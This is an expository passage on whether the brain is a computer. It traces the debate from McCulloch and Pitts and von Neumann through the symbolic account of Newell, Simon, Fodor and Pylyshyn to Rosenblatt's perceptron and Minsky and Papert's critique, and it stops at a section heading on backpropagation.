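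But neurobiologists mostly ignored the theory, according to Pitts's friend Jerome Lettvin, whom Piccinini quotes. Piccinini doubts that anyone today would accept its claim that a single nerve impulse has the content of a sentence. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* says the paper contributed to artificial intelligence and computational psychology, but also made people too confident that they understood how the nervous system computes.

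### Von Neumann's comparison

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described the design of an electronic computer using idealized nerve cells borrowed from McCulloch and Pitts. Engineers were therefore comparing computers to brains before most psychologists took up the comparison. In von Neumann's design, memory held both the program and the data, and a separate processor fetched instructions one at a time. Most computers still work roughly this way.

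Von Neumann spent his last years on the comparison in the other direction. He died in 1957, and his unfinished book *The Computer and the Brain* appeared the following year. He thought the nervous system looks digital at first sight, since an impulse either occurs or doesn't, but he stressed how much it differs from a computer. By his estimate, electronic components reacted at least 10,000 times faster than nerve cells, while nerve cells were far smaller and used far less energy. These differences favour a brain that uses many slow parts at once and a computer that uses fewer, faster parts one after another.

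Von Neumann also argued, from the brain's limited precision, that it cannot rely on long chains of arithmetic as a computer does. Computers of the time calculated with ten or twelve decimal digits. A nerve signals the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires, which he thought could convey only two or three digits. Errors accumulate in a long calculation. If each step makes the result 1% too large, the answer after a hundred steps is 2.7 times what it should be. With an error of one part in ten billion per step, the total error after a hundred steps is still negligible. He concluded that the brain probably takes fewer steps in succession and uses a statistical code, in which one lost impulse hardly matters.

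Von Neumann suspected that the brain's own language is quite unlike the logic and mathematics that people write down. This was a large disagreement with McCulloch and Pitts, who also thought the brain computes but had held that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic.

### Two definitions of a computer

Richmond notes in *How Computation Explains* (2022) that the debate over whether the brain is literally a computer has returned every few years. In 2022 the researchers Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued that the debate is useless because the two sides mean different things by "computer".

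In computer science, they say, a computer is "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function". A function is computable if an algorithm, a finite set of steps, can produce its values. "In theory" sets aside limits of time, memory and energy, which apply to laptops as well as brains. The word "any" excludes objects that can compute only some functions. For example, someone could use a thrown ball to calculate the path given by a formula, but the ball can't calculate anything else, so it isn't a computer under this definition.

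Richards and Lillicrap give two main reasons why brains meet this definition. First, a person with a pencil and paper can carry out any computer program, however slowly. Second, real nerve circuits can presumably do whatever artificial neural networks can, which in theory includes computing any computable function. They don't claim that a brain works like a laptop. Computer scientists also use the word "computer" literally when they speak of DNA computers, which work nothing like laptops.

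Outside computer science, people usually mean by "computer" a manufactured device that takes in data and works through it step by step. On this definition, Richards and Lillicrap say, the brain is plainly not a computer, and the comparison is poor even as a metaphor. Brains do many things in parallel, spread stored information across many cells, and constantly act on the world in ways that change what they sense next. They advise saying which definition one is using and, if it is the technical one, asking what kind of computer the brain is.

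The literal claim that can still be defended covers only the functions a brain could compute with unlimited time and paper. It does not identify the problems brains actually solve or the procedures they use, which are the first two of Marr's levels.

### Who programs the brain

The neuroscientist Romain Brette replied that this definition leaves out the most important feature of computers, that people can program them. Brette (2022), *Brains as Computers*, defines a program as a set of explicit instructions that fully determines in advance what a system will do. Someone could in theory assemble a circuit for any computable function from a large enough pile of electronic parts, but the pile is not a computer because it has no machinery for turning instructions into circuits.

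This is a good objection to one version of the argument from neural networks. By a well-known theorem, every function in a certain broad class can be approximated by some network, but a different function may need a different network, which someone must then build. A stronger result, published by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in 1995, avoids this problem because a single fixed network can run any program given to it as input. Its units, however, must hold numbers with unlimited digits, whereas von Neumann thought nerve cells were precise to only two or three. Richards and Lillicrap could answer that unlimited digits are a form of unlimited memory, which they had already set aside.

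Their argument from pencil and paper is harder to dismiss, because a person can follow someone else's instructions. Brette accepts that educated people are computers in this trivial sense, but he denies that this makes their brains computers, let alone the brains of cats and young children.

Brette asks who programs the brain if it is programmable. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that a separate mind does, but most neuroscientists reject this. Some say evolution does, but natural selection preserves random changes rather than writing instructions. Others say the brain programs itself by learning, so the strengths of its connections are the software and the rest is hardware. Brette objects that living tissue continually rebuilds itself, so it has no fixed part to serve as the hardware. A cat also can't program itself to play chess, even if an observer could in principle rewire its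 brain to do so.

Brette also distinguishes an algorithm from a model. An astronomer can simulate the planets with an algorithm that moves them forward in small steps, but the planets don't carry out any steps. Likewise, a neuron doesn't carry out the steps a computer uses to solve the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the nerve impulse. Anyone who says the brain runs an algorithm therefore needs to identify the elementary operations, and a working simulation is not enough.

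He is right about this, but a system can compute without being programmable, as a simple cash register does when it adds up a total. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* proposes that a physical system computes if its function is to manipulate variables according to rules, and if those variables could exist in different materials. The cash register meets this definition, but the planets don't, because manipulating variables isn't their function. By this definition the brain may well compute, even if Brette is right that it isn't a computer.

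His last complaint is that the comparison is circular. Engineers took the word "memory" from people, so neuroscientists who explain human memory by comparing it to computer memory are using a metaphor that came from human memory in the first place. This seems less serious, because engineers now have a technical definition of memory that does not mention people. The explanation is circular only if neuroscientists use the word without saying what in the brain corresponds to it.

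### What the vocabulary does

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta focuses on what researchers feel free to ignore once they accept the comparison between brain and computer. In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Chirimuuta (2022) points out that Marr explained all three of his levels with devices before he applied them to brains. A device's levels are easy to separate because engineers first decide what it should do, then how it should do it, and then what to build it from. Someone who programs in Python can ignore the circuits underneath. A neuroscientist who expects the brain to be similar can study its computations and postpone studying most of its biology.

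Herbert Simon gave the main argument for expecting this, in a story about two watchmakers. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, each part carries a 1 per cent chance of an interruption as it goes in, and an interrupted assembly falls to pieces. A watchmaker who must fit all the parts in one go succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). One who first makes stable units of ten parts completes each unit about nine times out of ten (0.99¹⁰). Simon concluded that evolution, too, must build complicated things out of fairly independent units, which scientists can study separately.

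The argument shows that stable units help during assembly, but not that they stay independent afterwards, and Chirimuuta gives reasons to think that they often don't. Evolution tends to find new uses for old parts, which leaves one part with several jobs and influences that run across levels in every direction. Researchers can miss some of what a part does. Neuroscientists long assumed that glial cells, which do not fire impulses, only nourish and support neurons, but these cells now appear to play some part in cognition. Chirimuuta wants researchers to keep simplifying, since they might otherwise understand nothing, but to stop treating a convenient simplification as evidence that brains are computers.

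Gomez-Marin, in his commentary on *Metaphors We Live By*, objects to dismissing the debate as semantics, since meaning is what people are debating. He adds that the metaphor varies with language. In 1955 IBM's French marketing staff avoided a word too close to "calculator" and chose *ordinateur*, so a French speaker who compares the brain to a computer pictures something that organizes. This would be strong evidence for his view if it led French neuroscientists to ask different questions, but he does not report that it does. He also suggests other metaphors, such as the brain as a valve that filters thoughts rather than producing them. He thinks research on psychedelic drugs could investigate this idea, but he names no result that would count against it.

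Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, are concerned with how the public understands the metaphor. They grant that the brain may be a computer on a mathematical definition, but argue that a literally true description can still mislead. Their example is that a gun is literally a hole-puncher, but an institution that advertised this fact would have to reconsider if people began using rifles to punch holes in their documents. They also point out that people make the comparison in both directions, saying that they can't "process" something and that a laptop is "sleeping". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra worried that talking about machines as people leads to talking about people as machines.

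Baria and Cross's main example comes from Stanford's medical centre, where administrators got Covid-19 vaccines before front-line staff. The administrators blamed an "algorithm", which was a simple formula that a few people had designed, and staff chanted abuse at the algorithm. The incident shows how a technical word can draw attention away from whoever made a decision. It is weaker evidence about the effects of comparing brains with computers, because nobody at Stanford needed to believe that an algorithm resembles a brain. Baria and Cross also wrote that AI could out-think people in only a few respects. That judgement is now out of date, but who is responsible for a machine's decisions matters at least as much when the machine is capable.

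### Which research decisions depend on the answer

If the dispute is only verbal, settling it should not change what neuroscientists do. Richmond comes close to this view when he says that whether the brain counts as a computer is a question of taxonomy, and that neuroscience has little to gain from an answer. He seems right about the word itself. Brette, Richards and Lillicrap agree that brains are very unlike laptops and that an educated person can follow a program. A laboratory could switch from one definition to the other and carry on with the same experiments.

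But people who call the brain a computer often make further assumptions, and some of these do lead to different experiments. One of Brette's examples is finding the source of a sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear up to about 0.7 milliseconds before the right. The brain might work out a direction from this delay and then turn the head towards it. Or it might use feedback, turning the head until the delay disappears without ever representing the direction.

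An experimenter can test whether an animal relies on feedback alone by playing a click that ends before its head starts to move. An animal that did so would have no sound left to guide its turn. Barn owls and people turn towards such sounds quite accurately, so their brains must retain something that varies with the sound's direction. This is evidence for a representation, though not for a sequence of separate steps.

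Chirimuuta's concern also affects what researchers choose to measure. Those who expect the brain's levels to be separable will record impulses and leave out the glial cells, while those who doubt it will alter the glia and see whether behaviour changes. The important disagreement is therefore about whether brains have the separable parts that computers have, which no definition of "computer" can settle.

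### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

Some neuroscientists hope to work out what the brain computes by recording enough activity and mapping enough connections. This hope is hard to test on a brain because nobody knows the right answer to compare with the results. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined trying this approach on computers. In his example, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and finds that those with display problems all have damaged video cards, but still doesn't understand how a computer works.

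Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out such a test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on a simulation of the chip for ten seconds each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the chip's "behaviour" was starting up each game, but they could record every transistor at every moment.

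They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The published counts add up to one more than the total number of transistors. Each of the 186 belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding binary digits, which that one game happens to need while starting. Yet by a common way of reasoning about brain damage, some of them would be classed as "Donkey Kong transistors".

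Their other methods also gave results that resembled real findings about brains. The registers and accumulator in the table are small stores for numbers the chip is using.

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "cell types" | There is one physical type |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | Those transistors do not directly control it |
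| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Registers affect the accumulator, but in *Pitfall* not the reverse | Each affects the other |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Some follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about the processing |

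Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not have given them a satisfactory understanding of the chip. They recommend testing methods on systems people already understand and running experiments that isolate a single operation. A better theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

The study's relevance to brains is less clear. A simple processor sends almost everything through the same few circuits, so most of its parts serve every game. Mammalian brains are much more specialized, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, and neurologists learned something true when they found that damage to the visual cortex causes blindness in a particular part of the visual field. On the other hand, the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one kind of part and no random noise, and its activity could be recorded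 completely. The study is a strong reason to distrust the step from "this part is necessary for a task" to "this part exists for that task", but it gives little reason to discard everything that neurologists have learned from brain damage.

The study also makes Chirimuuta's worry more pressing. Engineers understand the 6502 because its designers arranged it in levels, but standard methods failed to find those levels. If the brain's levels are less distinct, the same methods will probably do worse. Comparing the brain with machines that organize themselves by learning may not help either. Chirimuuta argues that these machines may resemble brains more closely, but that people understand them less well, so the comparison explains less. Von Neumann predicted that the builders of such machines would one day find them as baffling as complicated natural phenomena.

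### Where the comparison helps and where it misleads

Richmond thinks the most important thing neuroscientists get from computing is a way to build process models, a term he takes from Simon and Newell. A process model specifies how a system gets from a question to an answer, so it can predict how long the answer takes and which mistakes are likely.

The psychologist Saul Sternberg tested models of this kind in 1966. He had people memorize up to six digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 thousandths of a second to the response time. If people searched the list one digit at a time and stopped at a match, they would check only about half of it on average before answering "yes", so the time for "yes" would rise half as steeply as the time for "no". Sternberg found that both rose equally, and concluded that people check the whole list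 even after finding a match. Other psychologists later showed that a process that compares all the digits at once, but slows down when there are more of them, could produce the same times. The comparison with a program had led to a precise test and a result few people would have guessed from introspection, but the result did not establish that people search one item at a time.

The comparison is more likely to mislead when people have in mind von Neumann's design, which separates memory from the processor. They will then ask where the brain keeps a memory and how it moves the memory to wherever thinking takes place. As far as neuroscientists can tell, much of what a person learns is stored in the same connections that carry the activity when the person uses that knowledge. McCulloch and Pitts's nets had no separate memory either. It is partly reasonable to ask where the brain keeps memories,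 because damage to the hippocampus can prevent people from forming new memories of events while they still talk and reason normally, but a region specialized for memory still processes what it stores.

People also tend to assume that thought, like software, does not depend on its material. A program gives the same results on any machine that can carry out its instructions. Alcohol and anaesthetics change how people think, but this proves little by itself, since a faulty chip also disrupts a program. More significantly, healthy brains use chemistry to regulate themselves. Substances such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond, which a diagram of the connections does not show.

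Yet devices made of other materials can do the work of some parts of the nervous system. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged sensory cells in the ear and stimulates the auditory nerve with electrodes, and many deaf people who use one can understand speech. Nobody knows how much of the nervous system could be replaced in this way. The central claim of the symbolic approach, the physical symbol system hypothesis, implies that intelligence does not require any particular material, so its advocates need much of the system to be replaceable.

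## The case for symbols: thinking as rule-governed manipulation of structured expressions

The best-known defence of the symbolic approach is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn. From Turing's and von Neumann's machines they took only the idea that the computing relevant to thought consists of operations on symbols. They left open whether the brain performs these operations one at a time or many at once, and whether it has a central controller. They called this kind of claim "not a metaphor but a literal empirical hypothesis", and wanted readers to ask whether it is true, not only whether it is useful.

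### Symbols, rules and production systems

The standard definition of a symbol comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger pattern, which they called an expression. An expression designates a thing if a system can use the expression to affect the thing or to behave in a way that depends on the thing. A telephone number designates a telephone because anyone who has the number can ring it. In 1956, Newell and Simon began to write programs whose memory held lists of the addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking where the data were, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating more symbols.

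A rule pairs a condition with an action. A production system is an ordered list of rules together with a memory. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how one runs. The computer goes down the list, carries out the first rule whose condition is true of the memory, and then starts again from the top. For example, these four rules add two numbers, beginning with the right-hand column:

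1. If memory holds a sum greater than 9, subtract 10 from it and put a carry of 1 in memory.
2. If memory holds a sum, write it under the current column, erase it from memory and move one column left.
3. If the current column contains digits, add them and any carry, erase the carry, and put the sum in memory.
4. If the current column is empty, write down any carry and stop.

Given 47 + 38, the system runs as follows.

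| Step | Rule that applies | Action | Memory afterwards | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Add 7 and 8 | Sum 15 | |
| 2 | 1 | Subtract 10 and carry 1 | Sum 5, carry 1 | |
| 3 | 2 | Write 5 and move left | Carry 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | Add 4, 3 and the carry | Sum 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | Write 8 and move left | Empty | 85 |
| 6 | 4 | Stop | Empty | 85 |

Without rule 1, the system would write 15 under the first column and 7 under the second, and answer 715. Children learning to add make this mistake too. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving* (1971), liked production systems for a related reason. A production system can grow one rule at a time. A chess player who learns to notice a new kind of position, for instance, gains a condition and can attach a new action to it. Most computer programs do nothing useful if one part is missing, so it is hard to see how a mind could acquire such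 a program in small steps.

But a rule can describe a system that contains no symbols. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, gives the example of a thermostat, which follows the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the furnace; otherwise turn it off". Nothing inside the thermostat reads this rule. A single network unit could do the same job if it had a weight of 1 on the setting and −1 on the room temperature, and fired whenever the total was above zero.

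Touretzky therefore looked for evidence of symbols in tasks that need variables, which are placeholders that different things can fill. If John goes into a restaurant where Mary works, we expect Mary to bring the menu and John to read it. We expect the same of any customer and waitress, including people we have never heard of. In the addition rules, "sum" is a variable, which is why four rules are enough for numbers of any length.

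### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence (sufficiency), and that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system (necessity). The hypothesis concerns how intelligent systems themselves work, so it goes well beyond the observation that a computer could in principle imitate any intelligent system.

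They compared the hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for, long before anyone had identified most germs. Their evidence that symbols are sufficient came from programs. The Logic Theorist, which they wrote with Cliff Shaw in the 1950s, proved theorems in symbolic logic. Finding the same proofs by brute force would have meant examining so many possibilities that writing out their number would take hundreds or thousands of digits. The program typically searched about fifty branches, because it used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose promising steps. This showed that manipulating symbols is enough to prove some theorems, but the claim that it is enough for intelligence in general still depended on further progress.

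The necessity claim was riskier, because a single intelligent system that did not use symbols would refute it. Newell and Simon supported it with studies of people and with the lack of any rival theory. They pointed out that behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had never specified a mechanism that could carry out a complex task. That was a fair point in 1976, but it was much weaker ten years later, when connectionists had working models.

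### Solving puzzles aloud

To find out how people solve problems, Newell and Simon asked them to say what they were thinking as they worked, and recorded the results. People who explain their thinking afterwards may forget steps or invent reasons for them. One of the puzzles was this sum, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

```
  D O N A L D
+ G E R A L D
-------------
  R O B E R T
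```

There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters. Trying them all at five a minute would take fifty days without sleep, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less by working on whichever column has the fewest unknowns. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E plus any carry gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9.

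In one transcript, Subject 3 worked out that T is 0, looked for another T and found none. Subject 3 then turned to the next column, where two Ls make an R, and only afterwards remembered the carried 1, which means that R must be odd. Waterman and Newell model this behaviour with a production system. One of its rules is roughly "if you have just learned something about a letter, find a column that contains it and work on that column". Their sample rules do not reproduce Subject 3's second attempt at the L column, which they say would take additional rules.

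Researchers who can add a rule whenever a person does something unexpected will eventually fit any transcript, so a better test is whether the same rules predict what the person does next. The transcripts also have to be interpreted, and Waterman and Newell were writing a program to do this, partly because they wanted more objectivity than human judgement provides. But they gave the program their own theory's list of what a solver could know and do, so its results could hardly have contradicted the theory's basic assumptions.

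Simon and Newell reported that people who solve the puzzle all find the letters in about the same order, starting with T, then E and R, then A and L. They took this as evidence that people work on one thing at a time and have a small short-term memory. The order shows that people don't guess at random, but it shows less about how their minds work because, as Simon and Newell recognized, the arithmetic largely determines which letter anyone could work out next.

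Their evidence from chess is better. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that players follow one line of moves, return to the position on the board, and then follow another. A program can search more efficiently by keeping many positions in memory and going back to whichever looks best. The rules of chess allow people to do this too, but Simon and Newell argue that people use the less efficient method because they can hold only about seven symbols in short-term memory and need five or ten seconds to store each one for longer.

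By 1971 Simon and Newell had tested the theory in detail only on chess, logic and puzzles like this one. All three involve symbols on paper or pieces on a board, so a symbolic theory should do best on them. The theory also applied only after a person had decided how to represent the problem. Suppose 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament, and the problem is to find the smallest possible number of matches. Each match eliminates one player and 108 players have to go, so the answer is 108 however the players are paired. Trying to compare all the possible pairings instead would be hopeless. Finding the right representation is almost the whole problem here, and Simon and Newell admitted that they had only fragmentary ideas about how people do it.

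### The language of thought

In 1975 Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, the language of thought. On this view, to think that Ann sees Bill is to have an expression in the head with parts that stand for Ann, for seeing and for Bill. The expression's meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together.

Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this literally. If some physical relation in the brain joins A and B into "A and B", the same relation, or one that works in the same way, must join that expression to C in "(A and B) and C". The parts need not be side by side, since ordinary computers also scatter the parts of an expression around their memory. But the structure must affect what happens next, or the brain would not be using it.

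English is probably not the language of thought. "The flag is red and it is large" implies that the flag is red, but "the flag is red, white and blue" does not imply that the flag is blue, although both sentences use "and". In an inner language suited to reasoning, the form of an expression would be a more reliable guide to what follows from it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example of this is the rule "P and Q, therefore P". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* applies it to "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower", from which a program derives "Fred likes broccoli". The program only has to find the "and" that joins the two halves and copy whatever comes before it, so it needs no information about Fred or broccoli. The result must still be true if the original was, because "P and Q" is true only when both halves are. The same rule derives "(A or B or C)" from "(A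 or B or C) and (D or E or F)", and it works however long the halves are.

A program could just as easily follow a rule that turns "P or Q" into "P", and would then often go from a true statement to a false one. Logicians have worked out which rules about form preserve truth, and Turing showed that a machine can follow rules about form. Together, these results explain how a physical device could reason sensibly when each step depends only on the shapes of symbols. This explanation is a much better answer to Leibniz's mill than anything available in 1714, at least for reasoning. It works best for strict deduction, but most everyday reasoning is about what is likely. Fodor and Pylyshyn described extending it to such reasoning as a hope.

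### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with connectionists that the mind contains representations, but disagreed with them about whether these representations have parts. In the simplest kind of network, one unit stands for "A and B" and sends activity to another unit that stands for A, so the network can move from "A and B" to A. But the unit for "A and B" does not contain the unit for A, even though its label contains the letter A. The labels are there for people reading the diagram, and changing them would not change what the network does.

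Their argument that thoughts must have parts runs as follows.

1. Thought is productive. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and can always add another clause. A finite brain can manage this if it builds thoughts from a limited stock of parts, using rules that apply again to their own results.
2. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is what we should expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's.
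3. Thought is compositional. Thoughts that go together in this way are also related in meaning, because "loves" contributes the same thing to each. Similarly, a brown cow is brown and is a cow. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions, and knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help with them.
4. Inference is coherent. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". If a single rule applies to everything of this form, nobody should be able to make one inference and not the other.
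5. Structured expressions, and processes that respond to their structure, explain all four facts. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of no other explanation, so they concluded that the mind, at the level of thought, is not a connectionist network.

Connectionists mostly rejected the claim about productivity. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the psychologists who led the revival of networks in the 1980s, pointed out that hardly anyone can understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. This suggests that people know more about their language than they can use at any one moment. But nobody can observe an unlimited capacity, so Fodor and Pylyshyn did not insist on it. They argued for the same conclusion from systematicity, which is a claim about short, ordinary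 sentences.

They offered little experimental evidence for systematicity, although they cited Steven Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage of using different kinds of noun phrase before and after the verb. The claim seems obvious enough for adults who speak a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that it also holds for animals. They expected that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger, but they reported no experiment that tested this.

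Compositionality was also in dispute. Paul Smolensky, a leading theorist of connectionism, held that a concept such as coffee has a somewhat different representation in each context, with only a family resemblance between them. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that inferences depend on terms keeping the same meaning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion would not follow if "slower than" meant something slightly different each time. Saying that the relations are similar in the way that matters is not enough unless someone can specify which similarity makes the inference valid.

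### What a network leaves unexplained

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic, but argued that it need not be. An engineer could build one with a unit for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", but could just as easily leave one out, or build a network that simplifies "P and Q and R" but not "P and Q". They also imagined a network that draws conclusions only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays. Real minds don't have gaps like these. Saying that evolution happened to produce only networks without gaps restates this fact without explaining it. Defenders of networks later disputed whether the symbolic approach explains it any better.

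A distributed representation does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by activating the features John-as-agent, loving and Mary-as-patient (the person on the receiving end). To represent "Bill hates Sally" as well, it activates Bill-as-agent, hating and Sally-as-patient. The same six features would represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", so the network cannot distinguish the two combinations.

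More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would remove this confusion, but with 100 people and 10 verbs, the network would need 100 × 10 × 100, or 100,000, of them. A symbol system could express the same thoughts with 110 symbols and a rule for combining them.

Touretzky, who built networks himself, accepted much of this argument but thought Fodor and Pylyshyn went too far in applying it to all distributed models. He cited his own networks, which could put symbol structures together and take them apart. But these networks did not threaten Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, because they had already agreed that a network can implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do.

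Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the brain to the VAX, a widely used computer of the time. An engineer could accurately describe a VAX as a network in which electrical activity spreads between elements that switch on at a threshold, but that description would leave out the fact that the machine was running a program that manipulates symbols. By the same reasoning, the fact that nerve cells form a network does not show that thinking consists of activity spreading among thoughts. In Marr's terms, Fodor and Pylyshyn assigned networks to the implementation level. They made an exception for mental processes that consist of drawing statistical inferences, which networks might explain well, but they doubted that there were many.

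### Weak points in 1988

Learning was probably the most serious weakness of the symbolic approach. Simon and Newell had acknowledged that they could describe a skilled person's program better than they could explain how it developed. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that some learning consists of framing hypotheses and testing them against evidence, but they did not describe a mechanism for this. Some symbolic programs did learn, such as John Anderson's ACT*, a production system that learned new rules as it practised proving geometry theorems. Still, researchers wrote most rules by hand, while a network could adjust its weights from examples.

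Noise and damage also easily disrupted conventional programs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a network that has learned to recognize animals will probably still identify a donkey from a slightly wrong description, and may keep working after it loses some connections. A small error in a conventional program can crash it. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this objection concerns only how symbols are implemented, since a memory could spread the physical record of each symbol over a wide area.

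Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a similar reply to an argument about speed. People recognize a word in well under a second, and a brain that worked one step at a time could take only about a hundred steps in that time. They answered that brains may carry out symbolic operations faster than this assumes, or many at once. These replies are correct, but if speed and resistance to damage depend only on the implementation, the symbolic approach doesn't explain them, even though they are no evidence against it.

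The objection about graded performance was harder to dismiss. A person who only partly understands a task usually does something reasonable, whereas a program whose rules don't quite fit the situation often does nothing. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that several rules can apply at once and to different degrees, as rules did in some practical programs of the time. But they conceded that failing badly might be a real limit of the models then available, which perhaps were "simply not smart enough" to cope when their few methods ran out. They thought the networks of 1988 failed just as badly when given incomplete information.

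## The case for networks: thinking as activity spreading through weighted connections

In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists set out "to replace the computer metaphor with the brain metaphor", as one of their leaders, David Rumelhart, put it. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart recalls a student asking whether his theories would be different if computers had happened to do many things at once instead of one at a time. He conceded that they might, and replied that people had always taken their metaphors from the technology of their time, from Aristotle's wax tablet to the telephone switchboard. But a computer, unlike a switchboard, can simulate machines that work differently from itself, so researchers could use one to gain experience with a machine nobody had built, and take their metaphors from that.

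The machine they chose was a network of simple units, an idea almost thirty years old.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

*Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60* (Pater, 2018) traces modern networks to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the perceptron in 1957 and later described it as "first and foremost a brain model". The New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

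What a perceptron did was more modest. It consists of units with weights and thresholds, of the kind that grew out of McCulloch and Pitts's work. Each unit i adds up what it receives from the others:

netᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼaⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activity of a sending unit j (such as 1 for on and 0 for off), and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to i. The sum over all the senders is the net input. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. In Pater's example, one input unit comes on for black objects and another for stars. Their weights to an output unit are 0.75 and 0.34, and the output unit comes on if its net input exceeds 0.5. A black star gives 1.09 and a black diamond 0.75, so both turn it on. A white star gives only 0.34, which leaves it off, so the output unit comes on only for black objects.

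Rosenblatt's main contribution was a way for the network to find such weights itself. After each example, a teacher supplies the correct activity, or target, t for the output unit, and every weight changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = η(tᵢ − aᵢ)aⱼ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the output is right, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Suppose the weight for stars had started at 0.6, so that white stars turned the unit on as well. The target is 0 and the activity 1, so with η at 0.1 the weight falls to 0.5. The threshold rises by the same amount, to 0.6, and white stars no longer turn the unit on. The weight for black stays where it was, because that input was off and had no part in the mistake. Rosenblatt proved that repeated corrections of this kind will eventually give the right answer for every example, provided that some set of weights does.

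### What one layer cannot compute

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what a network with a single layer of adjustable weights can and cannot do. For some simple tasks, no setting of the weights works. The best-known example is exclusive or, which means "one or the other but not both".

Suppose a unit with two inputs could compute exclusive or, coming on only when exactly one input is on. It must stay off when neither input is on, so its threshold θ has to be above zero. It must come on for either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also comes on when both inputs are on and it should be off. No choice of weights can meet all these requirements.

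One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Researchers call it a hidden unit because it has no direct contact with anything outside the network. In a network that Rumelhart describes, the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, and its incoming connections have a weight of 1 from each input and −2 from the hidden unit.

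| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Net input to output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers would help, but they objected that nobody had a dependable way to train them. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's activity with a target, and knowing the network's correct output doesn't supply a target for a hidden unit. Minsky and Papert thought the question deserved research, though their "intuitive judgment" was that work on networks with more layers would be sterile.

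Interest in networks collapsed around this time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the book helped to deprive network researchers of American defence funding. Pater is more cautious about the book's effect, because network research may have been declining anyway, and points out that Rosenblatt's own group had also worked with networks of several layers.

### Backpropagation

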